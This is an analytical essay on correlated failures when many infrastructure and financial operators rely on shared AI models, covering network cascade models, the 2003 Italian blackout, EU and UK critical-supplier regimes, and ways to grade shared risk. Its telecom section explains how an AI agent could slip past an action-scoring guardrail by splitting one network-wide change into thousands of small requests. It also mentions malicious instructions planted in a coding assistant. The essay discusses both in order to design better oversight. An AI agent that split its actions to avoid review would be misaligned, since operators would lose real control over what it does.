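The collapse can also look as if it is stopping. A 2009 draft of Buldyrev and colleagues' paper gives a rule for calculating the size of the connected part after each stage of failure. If the first shock removes 40% of the nodes, the connected part falls to 53% after one stage and 43% after two. Between the sixth and tenth stages, it loses only about one and a half percentage points per stage. Then the losses speed up, and nothing is left after the fifteenth. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) shows the same long plateau and sudden drop in simulations with 128,000 nodes.

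Some networks have a few hubs with very many links, which usually help a single network survive random losses. In a coupled pair, however, a hub may depend on a partner node in the other network that has only one or two links. A regulator who graded nodes by their importance within their own network would put the hub in a high severity tier and its partner in a low one, even though the hub cannot work without its partner.

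Full dependence is an extreme assumption, and Havlin and colleagues also review a version in which some nodes can work without a partner, such as those with an emergency power supply. With an average of 2.5 links per node, a fully dependent pair of networks collapses after losing under 2% of its nodes. When 70% of the nodes in one network and 60% in the other need a partner, the pair collapses after losing about 25%. When 20% and 75% need one, the breaking point is about 40%, and the connected part shrinks smoothly instead of collapsing. Backups therefore let the networks withstand a larger shock, and enough of them also make the damage more gradual.

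### A vendor that runs 40% of the nodes

The model does not include the cause of the first shock, and independent failures would almost never produce one large enough. If 100 nodes each fail independently on 1% of days, the chance that 39 or more fail on the same day is less than 1 in 10^50.

Suppose that 40 of those nodes run on one vendor's AI model, that the model fails everywhere on one day in 200, and that a node stops when its model does. A little under twice a year, this common-mode failure stops 40% of the network's nodes at once. With four links per node, that loss is just past the threshold, so the dependence between the networks spreads the failure to all of the remaining 60%, including nodes whose operators never bought anything from the vendor.

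The harm grows much faster than the number of nodes on the shared model. If five vendors each ran 8% of the nodes and one of them failed, about 86% of the nodes would stay connected. Vendor failures would be more frequent overall, but the pair of networks would collapse only if all five vendors failed together.

The 38% threshold depends heavily on the number of links, so it would be a mistake to turn it into a cap on the share of operators that one vendor may supply. With three links per node, the pair collapses after losing 18% of its nodes, and with six, after losing 59%. The formula also assumes that the two networks are random and unrelated. A model of the Polish power grid that engineers often use has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, or about 2.4 links per node. For two random networks with so few links, the formula predicts collapse before any node fails. Real grids work, partly because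 engineers lay them out deliberately and run communication lines along much the same routes as power lines.

### What happened in Italy

Buldyrev and colleagues write that the shutdown of power stations in 2003 led to failures in an internet communication network, which caused more power stations to break down. They illustrate this with a simulated cascade that uses the real locations of Italian power stations and internet servers and connects each server to the nearest station. Havlin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original paper, call it a "cartoon".

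The official investigation describes a different sequence. UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), from the association of grid operators in continental Europe, gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:01 | A heavily loaded Swiss power line sparks to a tree and disconnects |
| 03:11 | The Swiss control centre asks Italy to cut its imports by 300 megawatts (MW) |
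| 03:21 | Italy completes the cut, but a second Swiss line is still overloaded |
| 03:25 | The second line also sparks to a tree; about 12 seconds later, Italy is cut off from the European grid |
| About 03:28 | The Italian grid collapses, two and a half minutes after separation |

The operators did not know that the second line could safely carry its extra load for only about 15 minutes. They could have asked Italy to switch off pumps that were using about 3,500 MW to move water uphill for storage. Instead they asked for a 300 MW reduction, and the line failed after 24 minutes.

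Italy had been importing about a quarter of its electricity. When it lost those imports, the grid's frequency fell, more power plants disconnected, and automatic cuts to demand could not make up the difference. The cascade spread through overloaded lines and unstable voltage and frequency within the power system. UCTE lists four main reasons for the blackout, and none is a failure of communication equipment that had lost power. There was also very little time for such a loop, since control equipment at substations usually has batteries that last much longer than two and a half minutes.

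Buldyrev and colleagues cite *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008) for their account, but that study simulated only how faults on the Italian grid would affect the country's research internet. It found that the communication network magnified the effects of those faults even when the two networks were only moderately coupled. This supports the claim that blackouts damage communications, but not the claim that the damage then affected the grid and spread the blackout.

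Communication failures did prolong the blackout by hampering efforts to restore power, and the last customers waited more than 18 hours. Dependence between the networks caused this harm, but it was very different from the sudden collapse in the model.

### The case that more coupling lowers risk

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) is the best reply to Buldyrev and colleagues. The engineers simulated the Polish grid with a communication network that had a useful function. They built that network by copying the grid's layout and rerouting 10% of the links at random, then connected a varying share of the power nodes to communication nodes.

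In Korkali and colleagues' simulation, electricity follows the laws of physics, so when a line fails, its load moves to other lines, which may be hundreds of miles away and may overload too. Once every simulated minute, a control centre collects readings from all the nodes it can reach, calculates the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines, and sends out instructions. The researchers ran 1,000 random failures for each setting and counted how often the grid could still meet at least half of the original demand.

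They tried three versions of the dependence between the networks. The table compares them with the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, which they also ran on the Polish grid.

| Version | When a communication node fails | When a power node fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues | Its power node stops | Its communication node stops | More risk |
| "Vulnerable" | Its power node stops | Its communication node stops | More risk |
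| "Intermediate" | Its power node keeps running without remote control | Its communication node may stop, depending on how much local demand is cut off | Less risk |
| "Ideal" | Its power node keeps running without remote control | Its communication node runs on batteries | Less risk |

The "vulnerable" version explains why the two groups disagree. It has the same realistic power flow and helpful control centre as the other two versions, yet more coupling still makes the grid weaker, so realistic physics alone doesn't reverse the result. Coupling helps when a power node can keep running without its communication node, because losing the connection then deprives the control centre of some information but doesn't spread the failure. Korkali and colleagues consider the "vulnerable" version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid making power nodes that dependent on communication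 nodes.

Other models give intermediate results. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) reports that a moderate number of connections between two networks best prevents the largest cascades, because each network can absorb some of the other's load. The same connections make small cascades more common. Korkali and colleagues, by contrast, found that the grid did best with either no coupling or full coupling in each version of their model.

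Their result is a limited guide to AI because their simulation began with random losses of power nodes, and the control software always worked correctly. They did not test a fault that disabled the control software everywhere at once or made it send harmful instructions. If a control centre cut demand in the wrong places, each extra connection could spread the damage.

### When an AI tool stops

Most AI tools in infrastructure are closer to the "intermediate" version than to the "vulnerable" one. If a demand forecast doesn't arrive, the power station still runs, and the operator can use yesterday's figures. Dispatchers in Phoenix kept taking emergency calls after CrowdStrike's update crashed their computers. The exceptions are tools that control equipment directly and have no manual or simpler automatic fallback, such as a model that routes all of a phone network's traffic.

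This greatly reduces the initial shock in the earlier example. The shock equals the share of nodes that use the model multiplied by the share of those nodes that stop without it. If 40% of the nodes use the vendor's model but only one in ten of those stops when it fails, the initial shock is 4%, and about 91% of all nodes stay connected even in a fully dependent pair. With four links per node, the pair would collapse only if about 97% of the nodes using the model stopped.

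This is arguably too reassuring, because operators may use a helpful tool to run their equipment with less margin. UCTE describes something similar before the Italian blackout. Grid operators had used computerised control and electronic data exchange, among other measures, to send more electricity across borders, while the growth of the electricity market led them to run the grid closer to its limits. In the simulations by Korkali and colleagues, a grid with no communication links behaves like an ordinary uncontrolled grid. A real grid that loses a tool after years of relying on it may be worse off, because its lines carry more load and its staff have had less practice working without the tool. The station would keep running when the AI stopped, but would be less able to withstand the next fault.

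### What the 2026 review found

*SoK*, an August 2026 review from Australia's science agency CSIRO, covers how AI failures spread between infrastructure systems. It warns that when several operators share a model or its suppliers, one compromised component could affect many of them at once. The review argues that heavy reuse of a few models increases this risk, though it doesn't present the risk as entirely new. In its example of a cascade, a tampered demand forecast leads to bad decisions about which power plants to run, protective equipment then disconnects parts of the grid, and several systems fail.

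The review also argues that AI protection systems could make a disturbance worse by reacting to one another, and that failures in linked software could spread too quickly for people to respond. It contrasts this with physical failures that take hours to spread. This overstates the difference, since the Italian grid separated from Europe within 12 seconds of losing its second line, and AI was not involved.

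The evidence for all of this is thin. Of the review's 226 sources, 157 concern new abilities to attack or defend infrastructure, while only 23 concern failures that spread between systems. The review calls the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" because such cascades are hard to observe and confirm. It cautions that the number of sources shows how much researchers have written about a risk, not how often it happens. For its claim about shared models, it cites a survey of risks from AI agents and a list of possible threats to them, neither of which is a record of infrastructure failures.

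Experiments could fill part of this gap. According to the review, researchers usually test one self-contained system, which cannot show a failure passing from one operator to another. They could learn more by connecting simulated power and phone networks, giving both the same AI model and switching it off everywhere at once. They could then repeat the test with the model running but giving wrong answers, a case that neither Buldyrev and colleagues nor Korkali and colleagues examined.

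## Financial regulators' oversight of critical suppliers

In the network model, the damage depended on how many nodes relied on one vendor. Rules for AI applications seldom require that number, but financial regulators have collected similar figures for years. They grade the largest banks partly by how much other institutions depend on them. Since January 2025, the European Union and the United Kingdom have had rules for supervising technology companies that serve many financial firms. The first companies listed for supervision include the biggest cloud providers, but none whose main business is AI models.

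### How a global bank gets its score

The collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 hurt many people who had never dealt with it. In 2011 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, introduced a score for globally important banks. It estimates how much harm a bank's failure would do to the financial system, not how likely the bank is to fail. The score gives equal weight to five categories.

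| Category | What regulators measure |
|---|---|
| Size | The bank's total exposures, such as loans and investments |
| Interconnectedness | What the bank and other financial firms owe each other, and the securities it has issued |
| Substitutability | Payments it processes, assets it holds for clients, and securities it underwrites and trades |
| Complexity | Derivatives, securities held for trading, and assets that are hard to value |
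| Cross-border activity | What it is owed and owes abroad |

For each measure, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. A 1% share earns 100 points, and the final score is the average of the scores in the five categories. A bank with at least 130 points needs extra shareholders' capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The requirement rises by half a percentage point at each of 230, 330 and 430 points, and by a full percentage point, to 3.5%, at 530.

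Suppose a bank has a 3% share in each of size, interconnectedness and complexity, 2% in cross-border activity and 8% in substitutability. Its average score is 380 points, which would require 2% of extra capital. But the Committee caps the substitutability category at 500 points, so the average falls to 320 and the requirement to 1.5%. For a bank with €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, the cap reduces required capital by €2 billion.

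The Committee added the cap because this category was raising scores more than intended for a few banks that dominate payments and custody. Those banks are among the hardest to replace, so the cap weakens the score in the cases where it comes closest to measuring dependence on a shared supplier.

Interconnectedness scores measure the debts through which losses could cascade from one bank to another. Sharing a cloud region does not raise two banks' scores, so regulators needed another way to find failures that begin at a supplier.

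### DORA's contract registers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information and communication technology. For each contract, the firm records the supplier, the business function it supports and, for the more important functions, how hard the supplier would be to replace. National regulators pass the registers to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. By combining the registers, the authorities can see which suppliers many firms share, which no firm could learn from its own contracts.

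The authorities then decide in two stages which suppliers are critical. The first stage is mostly numerical. The main threshold, 10%, applies both to the share of firms in a category, such as banks or insurers, that rely on the supplier and to the share of the category's assets that those firms hold. The authorities also consider whether systemically important banks rely on the supplier. In the second stage, they judge how badly a failure would disrupt the supplier's customers and how hard it would be for them to switch to another supplier.

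In November 2025 the authorities named 19 critical ICT third-party providers. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among them. The rest are also established suppliers of software, data centres, telecommunications and IT services. None is mainly an AI developer, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year.

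One of the three authorities leads oversight of each supplier. It can demand information, carry out inspections and fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate. It can only recommend changes to the supplier's service, but if the supplier ignores serious risks, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using that supplier.

DORA therefore counts dependent users, which the AI Act does not do when it grades infrastructure systems. But part of the count depends on how each firm grades its own functions, because DORA measures reliance by "critical or important functions". Firms have to record a supplier's subcontractors only if those subcontractors support such functions. If a hundred banks each used the same model for a minor chatbot, their registers would name the vendor but might not name the data centre behind it. A bank that used Claude this way in September 2026 could have had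 a complete register that did not list the data centre in Memphis.

### The UK's nine designations

Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and types of firms that use them. It can assess several services from one supplier together, so services that each look minor could jointly justify designation.

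The Treasury usually designates critical third parties on the recommendation of the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It made its first four designations in July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that it designated five more on 17 November.

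| Announced | Supplier | Main service to financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations, Oracle Corporation UK | Cloud computing and software |
| November 2026 | BlackRock Financial Management | Investment management technology |
| November 2026 | Bloomberg | Financial data and trading tools |
| November 2026 | Bottomline Technologies, Form3 UK | Payments technology |
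| November 2026 | Broadridge Financial Solutions | Processing trades and communicating with investors |

The three regulators jointly oversee these companies. They can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for critical third parties, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. This gives them more direct power over a supplier's service than the EU authorities have under DORA. The law doesn't limit how many companies can be designated, but the government expects the number to remain small.

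The UK rules took effect in January 2025 but did not bind any supplier until July 2026, because they apply to a company only after the Treasury designates it, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains.

### Should AI developers be next?

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, recommended that the Treasury designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. The Committee said it could not see why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers.

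Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the Committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". She wrote that an AI supplier could be designated if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. But she said the evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents, which can take actions by themselves, in a way that created systemic risk. She warned that this could change quickly.

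The Treasury designated only cloud and technology suppliers in July, and it added no AI developers in November. By early December, it had therefore followed the Committee's recommendation on cloud but not on AI.

A survey by the Bank and the FCA gives some support to both sides. Firms rated about 7% of the AI systems they reported in 2026 as highly material, down from 16% in 2024, though the number of such systems rose. Outside suppliers provided 53% of these systems, up from 35%, and 39% of all AI systems (Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they described their own systems. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships for cloud services and computing power reported in the same survey, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

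A materiality rating is another grade for one use at one firm, so the low share of highly material systems supports Breeden's caution less than it seems to. The survey's percentages imply that about nine in ten of the AI systems from outside suppliers have lower ratings. If many of those systems run on the same model, their ratings are a poor guide to what would happen if it failed. The figures don't show how many do, because they count systems rather than the models underneath.

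The Bank of England has also become more worried about AI. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published nine days after the second round of designations, warns that advances in AI are deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. This warning strengthens the case for examining AI developers, though the report doesn't identify one that meets the legal test.

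The best argument for waiting is probably that AI models may be easier to replace than cloud services. Both sets of rules treat a supplier as less critical if it is easy to replace. A bank that reaches several models through one cloud company may be able to switch models in days, while moving its records to another cloud could take years. However, the bank would have to retest its application with the new model.

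In the survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on contracts and assurances from vendors. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators hold the users of AI responsible for risks that developers create and may not disclose, or even know about. They would keep the user primarily responsible but give developers duties that match their knowledge and control. Microsoft, which is on both lists of critical suppliers, helped fund the research.

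### When the model runs but is wrong

The UK regime clearly covers an outage at a designated supplier, but it is less clear whether it also covers a model that keeps running and gives every bank the same wrong answer.

Suppose 30 banks use one supplier's model to value the homes that secure their mortgages, and an update makes it overvalue flats by 10%. The valuations still arrive on time, but every bank lends too much against flats, and all 30 are exposed to the same losses if prices fall. This could do more harm than a day without valuations, which would only delay lending.

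The FCA has said that the regime is broad enough to cover this kind of problem. In an update quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, it wrote that a critical third party's services could include "the systemic use of a common AI model (e.g. data bias, model robustness)". Both examples in the brackets concern the quality of a model's answers, not its uptime, so the Treasury could reasonably treat a widespread error as a service failure when deciding whether to designate a supplier.

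The rules that apply after designation are less suited to such errors. A supplier must report an incident that seriously disrupts an important service, or that could seriously harm the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of its customers' assets, such as data. The inflated valuations do not interrupt the service. They arguably damage the integrity of the banks' records, but a supplier could reply that its systems stored and delivered exactly what the model produced. The supplier would also have to notice the error before reporting it.

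*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) traces the problem to how regulators think about resilience. UK firms must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable, and show that they can stay within it. If a firm measures this only in hours of downtime, a model can become increasingly inaccurate without breaching the tolerance, as long as it stays available. Shelby recommends that firms monitor a model's inputs and the accuracy of its outputs, and decide in advance how inaccurate the outputs must become before the service counts as having failed.

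He also says that, within firms, staff who assess whether a model is fair and accurate rarely share a register with staff who plan for outages. The assessors may approve the valuation model without asking how many other banks use it, and the outage planners have no reason to act while it is available.

UK rules already let firms add other measures to the time limit, so a bank could set a tolerance for valuation errors now. Regulators could also use their existing powers to ask a designated supplier for its accuracy records. The gap in the UK is therefore mostly in how firms and regulators use the rules. DORA's wording is harder to apply to such errors. Its criteria mention the "quality" of financial services only as something that could suffer if a supplier had a large-scale failure to provide its own services. A supplier whose model answers every request, even wrongly, has arguably not failed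 to provide them.

### Suppliers that other sectors share

Designation depends on harm to the financial sector. HM Treasury notes that oversight covers only a company's systemic services to that sector, not its wider operations. This leaves two gaps for hospitals, power grids and phone networks.

If one company's model supported half of Europe's grid operators but no financial firms, neither DORA nor the UK regime could cover it, and energy regulators would need similar powers of their own. CrowdStrike is on neither regime's list of critical suppliers, although its 2024 update disrupted banks as well as hospitals and emergency services.

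Other sectors may use the same suppliers that financial regulators oversee. If the Bank of England persuades Amazon to strengthen a data centre that both banks and hospitals use, the hospitals benefit too. But the regulators assess how an outage would affect payments, not patient records, so a recovery plan that restored banking services first could satisfy them and leave hospitals waiting longer.

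Even within finance, regulators may not see companies further up the supply chain. SpaceXAI's outage in Memphis would have mattered to a bank that used Claude, but the bank's contract might be with Anthropic or a cloud company. The UK regulators can ask a designated supplier about its own suppliers, but they have no such direct way to learn about a data centre that serves only companies the Treasury hasn't designated.

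### A risk that more firms cannot dilute

Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee of the Federal Reserve Board have developed a mathematical theory of this problem. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, begin with one AI agent and adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × how far the harm reaches

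Nagaraj and Lee then consider a large group of agents built on the same model. Normally, a bigger group makes the average outcome more predictable because separate mistakes happen at different times, which is why an insurer with a million customers can predict its claims better than one with a hundred. But they show that a fault in the shared model sets a minimum level of harm on the worst days, however many agents join the group.

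In the earlier example, each tool fails on 1% of days. If all the tools share one model, half of those failures come from the model, which stops every tool on one day in 200. The table gives the average share of tools that are down on the worst 0.5% of days. In the middle row, ten vendors each supply a tenth of the tools, and their models fail independently.

| Arrangement | 100 tools | 10,000 tools |
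|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 5% | 1.3% |
| Ten vendors with separate models | 14% | 13% |
| One vendor with one model | 100% | 100% |

Adding tools helps greatly in the first row, barely in the second and not at all in the third. Moving from ten vendors to one makes the worst days about seven times as bad, even though each tool is as reliable as before. Most of the experiments on different vendors' models suggest that the models would share errors, which would reduce the protection from using ten vendors.

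Nagaraj and Lee distinguish this shared fault from a cascade between agents. Separating agents into groups that cannot easily affect one another can stop a cascade, but it does not fix a fault that every group already has. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any one model before problems occur, because monitoring and later detection cannot remove the shared risk.

They also argue that firms will spend too little on prevention. Suppose a safeguard costs a bank £2 million, saves it £1 million in expected losses and saves other banks £5 million. The bank will not buy it, even though banks as a group would gain £4 million. No single bank can fix this by being careful, which is the usual economic case for regulation.

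The theory's strongest claims, about irreversible harm, assume that no review can stop the harmful action in time. That may be right for an agent that sends money to a criminal within seconds, but a bank can reopen a loan application it wrongly rejected. Nagaraj and Lee show that the risk from attackers grows with the number of agents if the attacker's reward grows with that number while the cost of the attack stays the same. Using different safeguards at each bank would raise the cost and weaken this result. Their numerical values are illustrative, and they call fitting the theory to real data the main open problem.

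A single bank cannot remove the shared fault from the system, but it can protect its own customers with a fallback that doesn't use the model. If most banks did this, the worst days would be much milder even with one dominant vendor, though the theory gives a reason to doubt that they will do it unprompted.

By this reasoning, designation addresses only part of the problem. Neither DORA nor the UK regime limits a supplier's market share. Even if oversight halved the number of days on which a dominant model failed, all its users would still fail together on the remaining days. The bank score, by contrast, gives banks a reason to stay smaller, because a bank that becomes more central needs more capital.

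### What designation might cost

The UK has yet to decide how to share the cost of oversight. On 24 November 2026 the regulators asked how they should recover their costs, with responses due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). They are also collecting data on the income that designated suppliers, and others that may be designated, earn from systemic services. A fee based on that income would rise with a supplier's importance, as the capital requirement does for banks. DORA already requires fees in proportion to turnover. But a UK fee would cover only the regulators' costs, which are likely to be tiny compared with the harm from a major outage, so it would do little to discourage concentration.

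When the UK regulators consulted on the rules, suppliers wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information. Suppliers would bear the direct costs, although they may pass some on to their customers.

Critics could also object that designation entrenches the largest suppliers. A cautious bank may prefer a company that the Bank of England already watches, and a small AI developer may worry that winning too many banks as customers would lead to designation and costs it cannot afford. But smaller rivals avoid these costs until they are designated, which gives them a slight advantage. The UK regime is too new to show which effect is stronger.

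False assurance is a more immediate worry, because many firms already rely on what vendors tell them. A bank could treat designation as a mark of quality and check the supplier less carefully. To prevent this, the FCA stresses that designation is not authorisation and that firms remain responsible for due diligence and contingency plans. UK rules also forbid suppliers from implying that designation is an official endorsement. These measures may not be enough, because a bank's purchasing team could still see a supplier on the public list and assume it is a good one.

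The Bank and the FCA run their AI survey every two years, so the 2028 edition could provide early evidence. If the top three suppliers' share rose well above 79% while firms' knowledge of outside systems stayed near 24%, both objections would look stronger. This would not prove that designation was the cause, since the largest suppliers might have grown anyway. Comparing designated suppliers with similar companies just below the threshold would be more informative, if the regulators kept enough data on both.

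## Ways to build correlation into a tiering scheme

Regulators could account for shared failures by strengthening the duties in their lowest tier, adding up exposure across companies, or grading the shared component itself. They could also control how vendors release updates and how many companies depend on one model. We can compare these options in megawatts using an invented case from electricity forecasting.

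### Forty forecasts

Suppose forty electricity companies in continental Europe use the same AI model to forecast their customers' next-day demand. Each forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of 100 MW. One company can easily buy or sell that much power to make up the difference, so a per-application scheme would probably put all forty tools in its lowest tier.

Grid operators have to balance the total. If each of n companies has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two companies have a correlation of ρ, then

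typical total error = σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between companies' errors | Typical total error |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 630 MW |
| 0.1 | 1,400 MW |
| 0.3 | 2,250 MW |
| 0.55 | 3,000 MW |
| 1 (identical) | 4,000 MW |

Continental Europe's grid operators keep fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Forty identical errors would typically add up to more than that, although no single company's error comes close.

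The comparison exaggerates the danger, because a forecast error appears less suddenly than a reactor failure. Companies update their forecasts during the day and trade to correct the error. If they remove three-quarters of it before they need the power, the error falls from 4,000 MW to 1,000 MW. However, trading corrects the error only if the updated forecasts don't repeat it, and all forty companies may get their updates from the same model.

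Shared weather forecasts also correlate companies' errors, even when the companies use different models. If the correlation was already 0.3 before the companies bought the shared model, their total error was already 2,250 MW. Even a model that made all their errors identical would then add 1,750 MW, rather than the 3,370 MW it would add if the errors had been independent. A regulator should try to measure this increase before attributing the total error to the model.

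The table compares six ways a regulator could respond.

| Design | Data the regulator needs | A simple way to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher baseline for the lowest tier | None about sharing | Install a token safeguard that never triggers |
| Threshold on total exposure | Each company's model and typical error | Sell one model under several names |
| Second tier for the shared model | Number of users and how easily they could switch | Sell through resellers that each look small |
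| Register of dependencies | Each company's model, version, host and data sources | File an entry once and never update it |
| Staged release and tested fallback | Release dates and test results | Describe a new release as a change of data |
| Required diversity | Overlap between different models' errors | Buy two products built on the same model |

### A higher baseline

The North American grid standard CIP-003-11 strengthened the rules for low-impact sites without moving any of them to a higher tier. An energy regulator could similarly require every company to reject implausible forecasts and keep a fallback. The regulator would not have to find out which companies share a model, and no company's duties would change because a competitor bought the same product.

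This would catch a model that suddenly predicted zero demand, but not the errors in the example. For a company whose customers use 2,000 MW, a 100 MW error is only 5%. A check that rejects changes of more than 30% would accept all forty forecasts, even on a day when they were 4,000 MW too low in total. A limit tight enough to catch a 5% error would also reject many correct forecasts, because demand often changes by more than that when the weather changes.

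Companies that built their own models would also have to meet the higher baseline. That is reasonable for cheap safeguards that are useful to everyone, but harder to justify for expensive ones.

### Adding up exposure

To detect the shared error, the regulator could ask each company which model it uses and how large its typical error is, then add up the errors of all companies on the same model. If the regulator set a threshold of 1,000 MW, a third of the reserve, the total for the model would reach it with the tenth customer. A simple sum assumes the worst case, in which the errors are identical. The regulator could use each company's past forecasts to calculate the actual correlation and avoid penalising a model whose errors mostly cancel out.

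The same records would allow a grade for each company that reflects correlation. A company's contribution to the total is

contribution = covariance of its error with the total error ÷ typical total error

If all errors are independent, each company contributes 100² / 632, or about 16 MW. If they are identical, each contributes the full 100 MW. An ordinary grade would be based on 100 MW in both cases. The contributions add up to the total, so the regulator could divide the cost of extra reserves among the companies in proportion to their contributions.

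A company could not calculate this grade itself, because the grade depends on its competitors' errors. The grade could also rise without any change to the company's own tool. Vendors could distort the count by selling slightly different versions of a product under separate names, so the regulator would need to group products that share an underlying model or an update channel.

### Many small actions in a phone network

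Similar problems can arise inside one company when an AI agent makes many small decisions. In *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026), Ravi Kant Sharma of the telecom equipment maker Ericsson proposes scoring each action before it changes a mobile network. Each action's total is the sum of six weighted scores.

| Factor | Points | Weight |
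|---|---|---|
| Scope, from one network element to the whole network | 1–4 | 1 |
| Type of action, from reading data to shutting something down | 0–4 | 1 |
| Importance of the service, from connected devices to emergency calls | 1–4 | 1.5 |
| How independently the agent acts | 0–2 | 1 |
| How hard the action is to reverse | 0–2 | 1 |
| Unusual patterns in recent actions | 0–2 | 1.5 |

An action that scores below 5 takes effect at once, and the system logs it. At 5 points or more, the system checks the action against fixed limits, such as a maximum transmission power. At 9 or more, a separate validator must approve it, and at 13 or more, approval usually requires at least two of three validators.

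Sharma's example is an agent that tries to save energy by switching off an idle cell, the area that one piece of radio equipment covers. That equipment provides the only emergency coverage there. The action scores 13, two of the three validators object, and the system blocks it. Grading actions this way works well here because the danger comes from one identifiable action.

Suppose a faulty agent tries to reduce transmission power across a network of 10,000 ordinary cells. A single request to do this would score 4 for scope, 1 for changing a setting, 3 for ordinary mobile broadband (2 points with a weight of 1.5) and 2 for acting without supervision. The total is 10, so a validator would have to approve it. If the agent instead sends 10,000 requests, one for each cell, scope falls to 1 and each request scores 7, so the system would check only whether each new power setting was within the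 limits.

The score for unusual patterns would not prevent this. Sharma's method keeps a separate history for each combination of agent, setting and target, so the first change at every cell counts as normal. It looks for many agents acting on the same cell, but doesn't check whether one agent is acting on many.

An operator could still catch some of these changes. Sharma's fixed limits can include a minimum number of active cells in an area, which depends on more than one action. The operator could write a similar limit for total transmission power. It could also keep a running total for each agent and setting across all cells. This would need little new data because the system already logs every decision.

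Sharma has not tested the scheme on a live network and acknowledges that small changes in the weights can change an action's level. Even a perfect running total at one operator would not show that the same agent was making the same mistake at thirty-nine others.

### Grading the shared model

With a second tier for shared components, the forty companies could stay in the lowest tier while their vendor took on stricter duties. Financial regulators designate critical suppliers in a similar way. The vendor can correct the model, and it may be able to compare forecasts with actual demand across all forty companies. A regulator could require it to make that comparison daily and report any common bias.

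The second tier is harder to apply to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer may not know that forty companies use it, and the developer cannot withdraw a faulty version from their computers. The regulator would have to rely on the companies, or on whichever firm installs and maintains the model for them.

The second tier also depends on a register of who uses what. For the forecasting tools, the register should record the model and version, who hosts it, where its weather data comes from and what each company would use as a backup. The register wouldn't prevent failures by itself, but it could reveal that two apparently independent models use the same weather feed. Companies might have to update their entries with every major release, since a yearly filing could miss a change of host.

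Some dependencies are physical. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* points out that fibre cables, power lines and transport routes often follow the same corridors, so one storm or construction accident can cut several at once. That could make two data centres with different owners unreachable. A map of these dependencies, like detailed outage reports, would have to stay confidential.

### The US proposal

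Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The United States already has sixteen such sectors, including water and transport. Under ARI's proposal, a lead federal agency would work with AI companies on security standards, identify "systemically important entities" among them and share information about threats. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents would also apply to the sector.

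The proposal would give the US government a list of important suppliers, but it is unclear whether the forecasting vendor would be on it. ARI recommends that federal agencies classify AI systems by how advanced they are, their intended use, the sector that uses them and their potential effects on health, safety and security. These factors don't include how many users depend on a system, so a simple forecasting model might score low on every one, even with forty electricity companies relying on it.

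In 2024 the federal government declined similar requests to create separate sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI replies that no existing regulator covers AI on the necessary scale and that AI has unusual risks, such as attackers corrupting a model's training data. This is a good answer to the bioeconomy comparison but a weaker one to the space comparison, because ARI's own case rests on AI being part of so many other sectors.

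One of ARI's examples shows why regulators should ask about near misses. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The code failed to run only because it contained a syntax error. A regulator that counted only incidents that caused damage would have missed this one, although working code could have reached a very large number of computers through one update channel.

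### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

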